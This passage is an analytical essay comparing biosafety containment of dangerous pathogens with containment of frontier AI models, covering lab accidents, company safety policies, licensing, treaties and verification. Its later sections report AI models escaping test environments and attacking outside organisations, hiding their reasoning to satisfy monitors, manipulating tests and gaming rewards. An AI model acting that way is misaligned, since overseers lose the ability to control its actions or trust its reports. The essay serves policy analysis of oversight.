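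### One experiment from proposal to laboratory

Suppose a university team wants to know how H5N1 bird flu might become resistant to a new antibody drug. The simplest method is to grow live virus with the drug and study whatever survives.

1. The lead scientist compares the plan with the seven outcomes. It deliberately creates resistance to a treatment, and a resistant bird flu could do great harm, so federal funding is almost certainly out of the question.
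2. The team redesigns the experiment. It puts the flu virus's surface protein on a disabled virus that can enter a cell once but cannot multiply. The mutations that defeat the drug still show up, and nobody has made a resistant flu. A published list of those mutations could help someone else to make one, however, so the scientist declares the project potentially dangerous.
3. A university panel of at least five experts helps the scientist to write a first analysis of risks and benefits. If the funding agency is interested, they prepare a full assessment and a plan of safeguards, which covers computer security, access to the laboratory and what the team will publish.
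4. The independent body reviews the file and makes its recommendation to the agency.
5. The university's biosafety committee assigns the disabled virus to level 2. The team also wants to test the drug against ordinary live H5N1, which belongs at level 3 with extra precautions. This virus is a select agent, so the laboratory needs registration and each worker needs FBI approval.
6. The team orders synthetic DNA. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, notes that from July 2027 federally funded laboratories must buy it from suppliers that follow a national policy on screening orders.
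7. Work begins. If a researcher tears a glove while handling live virus, she leaves by the set procedure, doctors assess her exposure, and the laboratory reports any release to the select agent programme. If a result suggests that the work may meet the definition of the banned kind, the team must stop immediately and tell the university and the agency within 24 hours.

Most of these checks happen before anything dangerous exists. But the early ones rely on scientists to describe their own projects honestly, and even an honest scientist can be wrong about what an experiment will produce.

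Much of the new procedure was not yet in operation in November 2026. Harvard Medical School still listed the NIH's requirements as pending, and research that the NIH had already flagged remained on hold. One section of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue their guidance, while another gives them 180.

### What scientists object to

Few critics of the new policy oppose oversight itself. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford University who has long wanted stricter controls, said the policy's possible effects "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The microbiologists' society ASM (2026) finds the line between banned and "potential" research ambiguous, and warns that broad definitions and heavy penalties will hinder work on infectious diseases. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins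 University, pointed out that researchers do experiments because they often cannot predict the results.

The 2025 suspensions give these complaints some support. The NIH halted 40 projects, and about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and usually responds to antibiotics. Others studied antibodies and used no live pathogen, 虎嗅网 reports. A scientist who could lose five years of funding over a misjudgment may avoid a whole field.

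The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson (2026) defends the policy, replying that most of the seven categories already appeared in a well-known American report of 2004 and that scientists are best placed to foresee what their experiments might do. He is right about the categories, but the 2004 report proposed that experts review such experiments, not that the government refuse to fund them. An imprecise category does less damage when it only triggers a review than when it blocks funding.

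### How often containment fails

Infections were common in the early laboratories. A 1949 survey of about 5,000 American laboratories found 1,342 infections and 39 deaths, according to Garbuglia and colleagues. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) found published reports of 309 infected people, eight of whom died, and of 16 escapes. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues), a later review covering the years up to 2024, found 712 cases.

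All these figures are minimums. Few countries require laboratories to report accidents, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*, so reviewers depend on what scientists and journalists choose to publish. The difference between 309 and 712 probably comes more from how the reviewers searched than from worsening safety.

The American select agent programme has better data because it requires laboratories to report releases. They reported 639 from 2004 to 2010. Eleven of these involved an infected worker, and nobody died or infected anyone else. If the number of approved people stayed near the 2010 figure, there was about one infection for every 6,800 person-years of work.

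Rare accidents can do most of the harm even when the average is low. In 2019 a factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant while making an animal vaccine, and its exhaust carried *Brucella* bacteria into the surrounding area. By November 2020 the city had counted 10,528 infections, about 34 times the total in the review by Blacksell and colleagues. The worst case may be the 1977 influenza pandemic. The virus was almost identical to strains from the 1950s, which suggests that it came from a laboratory freezer or from a vaccine whose virus had not been weakened enough.

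High biosafety levels have not prevented serious mistakes. After the SARS epidemic had ended in 2003, the virus infected at least six laboratory workers in Asia:

- In Singapore, in September 2003, a student at a level 3 laboratory caught SARS from a contaminated sample of another virus. Investigators found poor training and poor records.
- In Taiwan, in December 2003, a scientist caught it at a level 4 laboratory.
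- In Beijing, in early 2004, four workers at one institute caught it. The infection spread to a nurse and to relatives. Nine people fell ill in the April outbreak, and a student's mother died.

Chinese officials ended the Beijing outbreak by quarantining hundreds of people. Quarantine works for SARS because patients mostly spread the disease once they are visibly ill. Stopping an influenza outbreak this way would be much harder, because people pass on the virus before they feel sick.

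In 2014, the CDC itself sent out anthrax that its staff had failed to kill, and one of its laboratories contaminated a mild bird flu with H5N1 and shipped it to another laboratory, which discovered the mistake. The same year, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a government storeroom near Washington. About 69% of the incidents from 2000 to 2021 involved mistakes in procedure, which better buildings cannot fully prevent.

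### The origin of COVID-19

Scientists and governments still disagree about whether the largest pandemic in a century began with a failure of containment.

Those who favour an animal origin point out that many of the earliest known patients had links to a market in Wuhan that sold live wild animals. Researchers later found genetic traces of the virus and of susceptible animals, such as raccoon dogs, in the same stalls. The first SARS virus also reached people through the wildlife trade. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market.

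Those who suspect an accident note that the pandemic began in the city with China's leading laboratory for SARS-like bat viruses, which did some of its work at biosafety level 2. In 2018 the laboratory and its American partners also proposed giving such viruses a feature that helps the pandemic virus enter human cells, but the funder turned the proposal down. There is no public evidence that, before the outbreak, the laboratory had the pandemic virus or a relative close enough to make it from.

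In January 2025 the CIA leaned towards a laboratory origin for Covid-19 with low confidence, while other American agencies had leaned the other way. A WHO expert group concluded in June 2025 that most of the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but said it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not shared the records it needed. If the virus came from a laboratory, a single failure killed more people than every other accident on record. Whatever its origin, no international body had the power to enter the laboratory to investigate.

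### Laboratories in other countries

Each country sets its own containment rules. The WHO publishes a safety manual but does not license laboratories, and no international inspectorate checks them. Nobody keeps a complete register. Garbuglia and colleagues cite counts of 43, 69 and 110 level 4 laboratories, the second of which includes some that were not yet finished. They also cite a count of 3,515 level 3 laboratories in 149 countries, nearly half of them in the United States. About 92% of the countries with a level 3 laboratory have no guidelines for research that could also help an attacker.

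Foreign laboratories nevertheless follow broadly similar practices, partly out of self-interest, since an escaped germ usually harms their own staff and city first. China issued national rules on laboratory safety in November 2004, months after the Beijing escapes. The Soviet response to the Sverdlovsk leak showed that self-interest is not always enough.

Funding gives rich countries some influence over laboratories abroad. The United States helped to build a high-containment laboratory in Kazakhstan, and American agencies can require grant recipients to meet American standards. The 2026 policy cuts off funding to Chinese laboratories, so American money will not pay for a dangerous experiment there, but the United States also loses a way to set conditions and see what those laboratories do.

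Scientists in different countries also share professional norms. They want to publish in the same journals and work with the same colleagues, which helps to explain why Chen joined the influenza pause of 2012. Networks of high-containment laboratories share training and procedures, and laboratories can seek outside certification under ISO 35001, an international standard for managing biological risks. Participation in all these schemes is voluntary, so Garbuglia and colleagues want an independent international body to audit laboratories. These norms have little influence on a military programme whose scientists do not publish.

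Smallpox is the main exception to purely national control. After the disease was eradicated, governments agreed through the WHO to keep the virus in only two places, one in the United States and one in Russia. WHO teams inspect both, and a WHO committee reviews the research. But according to former Soviet officials, the Soviet Union secretly produced smallpox as a weapon in the 1980s, while it was one of the two countries officially entrusted with the virus.

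## Could AI research be contained in the same way?

Some people reject the choice between stopping AI research and leaving it free. They want to contain it, as governments contain work on Ebola and bird flu. Their argument has three steps:

1. Dangerous research can produce knowledge and defences that people need.
2. A country can confine the research to approved sites, under safeguards that get stricter as the hazard grows.
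3. The country therefore keeps its capability without either stopping or racing freely.

The main doubt is about the safeguards, because AI companies have had trouble containing the models they already have.

### Who wants containment, and why

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, was an early supporter of containing AI. In 2023 he argued that AI could escape human control unless people contained it, and that governments should license powerful systems, according to Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023). He later moved to Microsoft and now sounds less confident. In Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, he writes that people would have to contain a self-improving system constantly and forever, and that every company and government would have to take part. He says nobody he has met has a reassuring answer about how to do this.

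Studying dangerous models produces useful knowledge. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model from wide release because the model was skilled at cyberattacks, as Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* recounts. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic let selected organisations use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Anthropic (2026) later announced that about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries would join. A country that had stopped at an earlier model would not have had this help, though it would have needed it less if its rivals had stopped too. The value of contained research therefore depends partly on what rivals are building.

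The Persuasion article itself rejects containment for systems far more capable than people. It argues that they would be agents with their own objectives, that no technical method of controlling them is in sight, and that only an international ban would be enough. A supporter of containment can accept this and still want to contain the models that come before superintelligence, but someone would then have to decide which model was the last one safe enough to build.

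### Safety levels at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic came closest to copying the biosafety levels. Its AI Safety Levels were modeled directly on them, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Biosafety Levels*. Under the policy it published in September 2023, a model that crossed a stated threshold, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, would require stricter safeguards. Anthropic described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely blank, hoping to fill them in as it learned more.

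Anthropic has applied its Level 3 safeguards to some models since May 2025. They include software that screens questions and answers for dangerous content, exemptions for trusted users, and protection against theft of the model weights. Anthropic found the costs reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's original policy, which suggests that safeguards can spread between competitors while they cost little.

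Anthropic gave up defining the higher levels in February 2026, having concluded that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of July 2026, instead sets out four thresholds:

- AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
- AI that can replace the rare experts needed to design new ones
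- AI that companies rely on heavily and that could plausibly sabotage their work
- AI that can automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as weapons development or AI itself.

A developer that crosses one should make a strong argument that catastrophe remains unlikely. This is a recommendation to the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. This closely resembles the futility argument.

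The policy does include two conditional promises to delay development. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can show that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. In the most likely case, where several companies are close together and some are careless, neither promise applies. In February, Anthropic withdrew an earlier commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It can still choose to pause, as it did in November.

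In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Oxford research group GovAI prefers this candour to promises that a company would not keep. But it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the new system still relies largely on self-reporting.

OpenAI has also loosened the Preparedness Framework, under which it grades its models. It once said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk. In April 2025 it said it would consider releasing one with a "critical" risk if a rival had already released something similar, Fortune (2025) reported. In September 2026 it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical level of hacking capability, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI argues that stronger safeguards reduce the risk from a dangerous capability. It said it would limit Astra's most powerful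 hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). By then it was already rewriting the framework, because models were approaching or reaching thresholds that were mostly hypothetical in 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Licences, secure sites and outside evaluators

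AI companies' safety levels are voluntary, but a licence would be compulsory. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023) studied the American select agent programme as a model for licensing AI. The programme appealed to them because it covers research as well as finished products and leaves low-risk work alone. It has also had some effect, suspending or revoking the permissions of about ten of its roughly 300 registered organisations by 2016 and preventing about ten hazardous experiments by late 2021.

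A fixed list misses new dangers, so they prefer Canada's system, which keeps a list but also requires a licence and a risk assessment for work on novel engineered pathogens. But they doubt that anyone can assess very uncertain risks reliably, and suggest that containment may also require governments to slow or pause AI development until assessment improves.

The United States has no such licence for frontier AI. The federal government reviews models before release, but companies take part voluntarily. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, which is closer to a disclosure rule than a licence.

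Without a licensing body, companies make some of these decisions themselves. Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, objected that a company like Anthropic can decide that a kind of biological research is dangerous and "just shut it down" (Honigsbaum, 2026, *Regulate or die!*). A public body would at least have to answer to a government for such decisions.

The investor Ian Hogarth, who later led the British government's AI safety body, described a stricter arrangement in the Financial Times in 2023. Researchers would build the most capable systems only inside a highly secure facility with no connection to outside networks, and nobody could sell a system until they had proved it safe. No such facility exists, but companies have built weaker versions. OpenAI, for example, no longer connects its training environments for frontier models to the live internet, and it puts several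 layers of barriers around them.

Protection against theft also falls short. RAND grades the security of model weights on a scale from 1 to 5. Anthropic recommends roughly level 4 once a model could automate AI research. Level 5 is meant to stop the most capable states even when a theft is their top priority, and RAND calls it "currently not possible". Insiders are another gap. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that its own level 3 security standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, arguing that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risks the standard addressed. The select agent rules put much more emphasis on insiders, and the anthrax letters of 2001 suggest that this emphasis is justified.

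Outside evaluators, the first of Amodei's three steps, have begun work at Anthropic. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also accept independent auditors, according to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible, but agreeing to do so may*. Both companies' commitments are voluntary, and The Indian Express' *Let AI safety catch up* calls for governments to make them compulsory. A select agent inspector can get a laboratory's registration suspended, but an evaluator at an AI company can only report what it finds. METR could not publish all of its findings.

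### One shared laboratory

A more radical idea is for rivals to do the dangerous work together. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would forbid such work everywhere else. The three researchers did not try to show that governments would agree to this.

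The nearest biological precedent is the agreement to keep smallpox virus at only two sites, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it. The Soviet Union also rejected an older plan, proposed in 1946 by the American diplomat Bernard Baruch, for an international authority to control all dangerous atomic work. It refused partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the system was running. China could object in the same way to a joint laboratory that began while American companies still held the best models.

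A shared laboratory would remove the fear of falling behind, since members would have the same system at the same time. But it would work only if everyone stopped AI research outside it, so it would need as much agreement and checking as a joint halt. A September 2026 editorial in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, called for the United States and China to impose strict international containment rules on self-improving models. This would require less, since each country would presumably keep its own laboratories, but neither the rules nor a shared laboratory exists.

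### A new virus strain and a new model

Suppose a private laboratory wants to make a strain of bird flu that spreads more easily, and a company wants to train a model with a trillion weights. Each wants to contain what it makes.

The virologists know the parent virus, the change they are looking for and whether a vaccine exists, so they can choose their precautions before they start. The strain may still behave in ways they did not expect. The company knows how much compute it will use and roughly how well the model will predict text, but not which dangerous skills will appear. OpenAI slowed Astra's release in August because it could not rule out a critical level of hacking skill in a model it was already building. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said that with AI "you should expect the unexpected", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face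 breach*.

Even a finished model is hard to assess for risk. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that it is high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models appear before such trials finish. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* predicts that risk will be harder to assess in biology than in hacking, because experts have not agreed on what should count as dangerous.

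The threshold for automated AI research is just as hard to apply. One way to cross it is for AI to double the rate of progress. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but the confidence interval includes values above and below two, so this figure alone can't establish whether the company had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's definition also has further conditions.

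Biosafety officers apply stricter precautions to an unfamiliar germ than it may need until they know how dangerous it is. AI companies can do the same, and Anthropic says it has applied the stricter safeguards in unclear cases. Governments could also grade some of AI's ingredients by risk, including training data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that researchers have proposed restricting a narrow band of biological data, such as data that link a virus's genes to how easily it spreads, before anyone trains a model on it. Restricting these data would help against biological misuse but do little about loss of control.

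The most serious flaw in the analogy with flu research is that a capable AI model could undermine its own containment, and this flaw gets worse as models improve. A flu virus can mutate during the work, but it cannot search for gaps in the laboratory's defenses, and a filter that stops it today will stop it tomorrow. A capable model can search for weaknesses, and it may behave well only while people are watching. Anthropic admits that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, in which case the company would be judging its safeguards partly on evidence that the model had shaped. Models also write most of the code at Anthropic, perhaps including some of the code that is supposed to contain them.

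The virus and the model are both harder to contain because they can be copied. A thief needs only a drop of the virus, which multiplies by itself, but also needs the laboratory skill to handle it. The model's weights take up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A thief could copy them in about 27 minutes over a connection that carries 10 billion bits a second. If the company limited outgoing traffic to 10 million bits a second, copying them would take more than 18 days, which gives guards time to notice. Anthropic announced limits on outgoing traffic when it adopted level 3, but these do not stop an employee with access to the weights from carrying them out on a disk.

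AI training would be easier to monitor than the flu work because there would be fewer sites to inspect. Thousands of level 3 laboratories could do the flu work, whereas perhaps a dozen companies train models near the frontier, and they need enormous data centres to do it. But this advantage applies only to training, since a stolen model would run on chips costing a few hundred thousand dollars.

After an experiment, the virus stays in a freezer, and only findings or perhaps a vaccine leave the building. An AI model, by contrast, is the company's product, and selling access to it pays for the next one. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when OpenAI announced Astra's release. If the model is closed, the company still keeps the weights and can refuse requests or cut off a customer. Open-weight release ends containment completely, so a country that wanted to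 contain its most dangerous models would have to ban the release of their weights.

A company can also keep a model entirely to itself and still use it. Anthropic said in August that it had no plans to release a model it called Model 2, but its staff used it heavily for coding, work by agents and producing data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

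If the flu virus escapes, people fall ill within days. Doctors can identify the strain, isolate patients and start on a vaccine, although flu spreads too early for quarantine to work well. If the model misbehaves on its developer's computers, staff may be able to stop it much faster. OpenAI has built a "control room" that can halt a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an order, but this works only if somebody notices the problem and the model is still on OpenAI's machines. A copy elsewhere would make nobody ill, so it could go unnoticed for months. It would still need many advanced chips, which would make it harder to hide than a vial of the virus.

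### How well companies contain their own models

In 2026 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped their test environments, and some attacked outside organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) and the Hindustan Times. The known damage was small. Pathogen laboratories also have accidents, but the American select agent programme collects enough reports to estimate how often workers become infected. No comparable figure exists for AI, because companies choose what to disclose and nobody publishes how many hours their models run. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether containment at AI companies is improving.

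OpenAI responded much as a laboratory does after a leak. The company says it paused some frontier training for two weeks, continued smaller work under stricter controls, and held back its largest run until 28 August. In a separate statement in August, it said that a significant number of projects would stay paused until they met the new security standard. After another containment failure on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. The company deserves some credit for stopping the work and admitting the failure, but the second halt came only about three weeks after the large run had restarted under the new safeguards.

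OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes different protections for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI had concluded from the earlier incident that it could not rely on sandboxes alone. Once employees use a model inside the company, OpenAI relies more on monitoring and on the model's own good behaviour, because the model may then have access to the internet, internal messages and the company's code. This is a real departure from biosafety, since a level 4 laboratory does not rely on the virus to behave safely.

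The most worrying evidence comes from employees. They told Axios for its 24 November report that some unreleased models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Part of the problem is reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to win rewards by getting round the rules, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

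OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and conceded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." That concession matters because the core of the containment proposal is confining models to approved sites. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* mentions a possible compromise, in which companies would offer their best models only for business, scientific and mathematical uses. This would reduce misuse by the public but do little about the danger inside the companies.

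The Axios report relies on anonymous sources, and neither company has published the tests they described. Some of the sources may want to influence a dispute with their managers. But more than two dozen people spoke to Axios, they work at or know two competing companies, and neither company denied in its reply that its models were hard to control.

Companies' plans for dealing with an escape also look weak. Guidelight AI Standards graded five companies on what they had published, and OpenAI came first with three points out of five, according to ZURB. Anthropic and Meta scored lowest, and Meta showed no evidence of any plan. The grades may be too harsh, because companies could have plans they haven't published. A lawyer told TechCrunch that a company may face a deceptive marketing claim if it publishes a very specific promise and then breaks it.

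In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons*, the virologist Rasmussen (2026) retells the year's AI incidents as if viruses had leaked from competing laboratories, and the public grows increasingly alarmed that the laboratories regulate themselves. She is right that virologists work under outside rules and AI companies mostly under their own. Her claim that virologists do not take catastrophic risks is more doubtful, given the long dispute over gain-of-function research.

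### What containment does to the argument from rivals

Containment partly answers the disadvantage claim. A country that contains its research can keep training models, and loses only the speed that the safeguards take away. The Next Web puts OpenAI's overhead at about 20% of compute. If research capacity grows with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, a developer that gave up a fifth of its compute would slow by about a tenth. That is far less than the slowdown the leader in Gan's worked example could tolerate.

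Interruptions may matter more. OpenAI's halts of two weeks and 11 days total 25 days, about a tenth of an eight-month lead, although some work continued during them. A company that needed two such halts every four months would lose 75 days a year. These are rough figures from one company in a bad year, and safeguards strong enough for more capable models may delay work far more.

Containment can also protect a lead. Guarded weights and restricted access leave followers less to copy, which lengthens catch-up time in Gan's model. A government that wants to beat China therefore has its own reason to fund much of the security that containment needs. It has less reason to accept the other parts of containment, such as delaying a model that might deceive its testers.

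The futility claim is harder to answer. In the earlier example, an American and a Chinese project each carry an independent 10% risk of a worldwide catastrophe. Suppose good containment cuts a project's risk to 2% and poor containment cuts it to 5%. The figures are invented.

| | Chance of catastrophe with good containment | Chance with poor containment |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country contains its project | 19% | 19% |
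| Only the United States does | 12% | 15% |
| Both do | 4% | 10% |

If the United States stopped alone, the chance would be 10%. Good containment would give it most of that benefit while letting it keep its programme, which is the best argument for containment as a policy for one country. But nothing the United States does at home can bring the total below 10%, because that risk comes from China and only Chinese containment can reduce it. If containment is poor, both countries could adopt it and be no safer than if one of them had stopped.

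The table leaves out defences. If contained American research produced ways to detect or resist an escaped Chinese system, it would also lower the risk from Chinese research. Project Glasswing is a modest example of a defence against cyberattacks. Nobody has shown that a similar defence would work against a system much more capable than the defending one.

### Would rivals contain their work?

AI developers have less self-interest in being careful than laboratories that handle germs. A system that escapes through a network can harm people on another continent as quickly as people next door, and much of the harm in 2026 fell on organisations that had no part in the tests. The developer still suffers embarrassment, delay and perhaps lawsuits. A catastrophic loss of control would also harm the system's owner, but that warning would come too late to be useful.

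Competition tempts developers to be less cautious. OpenAI's 2025 rule about rivals' releases and Anthropic's 2026 policy both make the company's caution depend partly on what its competitors do. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes a similar case. The Defense Department cut its use of Claude after a dispute with Anthropic over safeguards, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. If American companies under one government behave this way, a Chinese company has little reason to accept heavy burdens alone.

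There is also less sign of containment in China. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba publish no safety framework, according to Axios. They may have undisclosed safeguards, and Chinese researchers can test for danger. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory examined 18 models for risks that included deception and help with biological weapons. But Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, which helps them win users abroad. They would have to withhold the weights of any model that needed containing, and losing that advantage might trouble them more than the cost of a better sandbox.

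Smith (2026) argues in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that China must first be convinced that the danger is real. Chinese officials already write about loss of control, so the harder task may be to convince them that the danger is close enough to justify the expense. Containment would be easier for them to accept than a halt, because China could keep its programme and go on trying to catch up, and many of the safeguards would also protect its secrets from American spies.

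## Binding rivals by agreement or by force

The fourth premise of the futility argument is that a state that stops developing AI cannot make its rivals stop too. It could seek an agreement that they stop, or put pressure on them, for example by denying them chips or threatening to wreck their data centres. The premise seems to overstate the difficulty of stopping Russia and North Korea, which depend on other countries' chips and models. Pressure has slowed China but not stopped it, and an agreement with China would hold only if inspectors could detect cheating quickly and cheaply.

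### A treaty in draft

In November 2025 Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead it as the first members of an executive council. Other countries could join the treaty, and powerful ones might also join the council. The council would stay small so that it could change the rules quickly.

The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and does not restrict smaller ones. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model with 20 billion weights on eight trillion tokens takes just under 10²⁴ operations. Frontier developers passed the 10²⁴ limit long ago. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about four times that many operations.

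Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. At 40% of their theoretical speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a hidden cluster of that size would be of little use for training a forbidden model.

The most controversial part of the draft would ban research that makes general models more capable, while allowing work on narrow systems such as self-driving cars. It would do so because such research reduces the number of operations needed to reach a given capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this number falls threefold each year. If that continued for five years, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 4 × 10²³, and 16 H100s could train it in about two years. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. A single invention can also bring sudden progress, as when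 the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold.

Countries that joined would get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that refused would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work.

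Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up its lead, that inspectors might learn secrets, and that a government could misuse powers to track chips and researchers. Members would also keep their existing chips, so a government that abandoned the treaty could start training immediately. If members scrapped their chips and chip factories instead, rebuilding them might take a decade or more, but people could no longer use today's AI.

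The draft may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues thought it would work if governments adopted it immediately. They warned that once AI could do much of AI research, governments would also have to control how people run existing models, which requires more intrusive checks. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest AI is close to that point. A treaty signed now would probably have to let inspectors see what the companies' unreleased models are working on.

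### What inspectors could check

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that each government needs enough confidence that the other is constrained, but does not need to trust it. The United Nations' *verification of frontier ai* (2025) lists several things that outsiders could verify now or soon, including how much compute a developer has, where it is, how much of it goes to training, and where the training data came from.

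Counting chips is the natural starting point, because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips and few factories can make them. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre, but older chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues expect each side to suspect the other of hiding some, so they propose that police and intelligence agencies search for them using sales records, electricity use and surprise inspections. China would have to declare many chips that its companies obtained by smuggling. Even a complete count would not show what the chips were being used for.

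Inspectors inside a data centre could often tell whether its chips were training a model or running one for customers, because the two load the chips and the network differently. Reinforcement learning makes this harder to tell, because a model trained this way spends much of its time attempting tasks, which uses the chips in much the same way as serving customers. Inspectors also cannot visit sites they do not know about, and governments would hesitate to admit foreigners to buildings that hold military work or valuable model weights. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips could report how owners use the chips, but engineers are still developing these devices.

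A treaty could also require developers to record each training run and save copies of the weights along the way. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit described how inspectors could repeat short stretches of the training and see whether they got the same weights. A developer would find it hard to forge records that passed this check. But the records would cover only declared runs, and they would not reveal a better training method that a researcher had thought of but not yet used.

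Intelligence agencies would have to look for undeclared sites. Satellites can spot a large data centre by its power supply, cooling equipment and heat, and informants can describe the work inside. Small sites and research that needs few chips are much harder to find. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research, so interviews and whistleblowers could help detect it. But Western agencies underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme for almost 20 years.

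### Amodei's four levels and Plan A

Governments could begin with something smaller than a halt. Amodei describes four levels of coordination with China, which HK01's *AI進化太快恐失控！Anthropic倡減速 OpenAI為安全同意踩煞車*, an article from a Hong Kong news site, sets out from the least demanding to the most:

1. a ban on plainly dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons
2. common tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before a model's release
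3. a speed limit on recursive self-improvement
4. a worldwide slowdown or pause, which he considers unlikely in the near future.

Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, notes that in a CBS interview Amodei would say only that the United States and China could probably agree to ban AI for bioterrorism. Such a ban would do little about loss of control. Shared tests might reveal a dangerous model, but only after someone had built it.

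Amodei compares the speed limit to SALT, the Cold War talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles while keeping enough to deter each other. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that satellites can count missiles, but nobody has built a tool to measure how fast AI improves itself. The legal waiting period that Amodei proposed in November partly answers this objection, because an evaluator with access to a company's logs could check whether the company had waited. China and the United States would both have to admit such evaluators to their laboratories.

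The AI Futures Project's Plan A is more ambitious. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause each side declares its compute and opens its research to the other. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies train models only at audited sites.

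Plan A would let models become much more capable before the pause than the treaty by Scher and colleagues would. People would get more of AI's benefits, but a stolen model or a secret project would be more dangerous. The dates also look late. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, describes AI as already superhuman at many aspects of software development, so AI may match top experts in many fields well before 2035.

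### When an agreement pays

Gan uses a mathematical model to ask whether two rivals would keep such an agreement out of self-interest. In the main example, each country values its survival at 1 and control of the technology at another 4. If both pause or both race, each can expect half of that control. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8, while pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs are:

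- both pause: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 each
- both race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 each
- one advances secretly and the other never responds: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 for the cheat, and 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 for the other.

Without monitoring this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries race. With monitoring, a country that discovers cheating in time can restart its own programme. Both then race and get 1.0. If *p* is the chance of timely discovery, cheating is worth:

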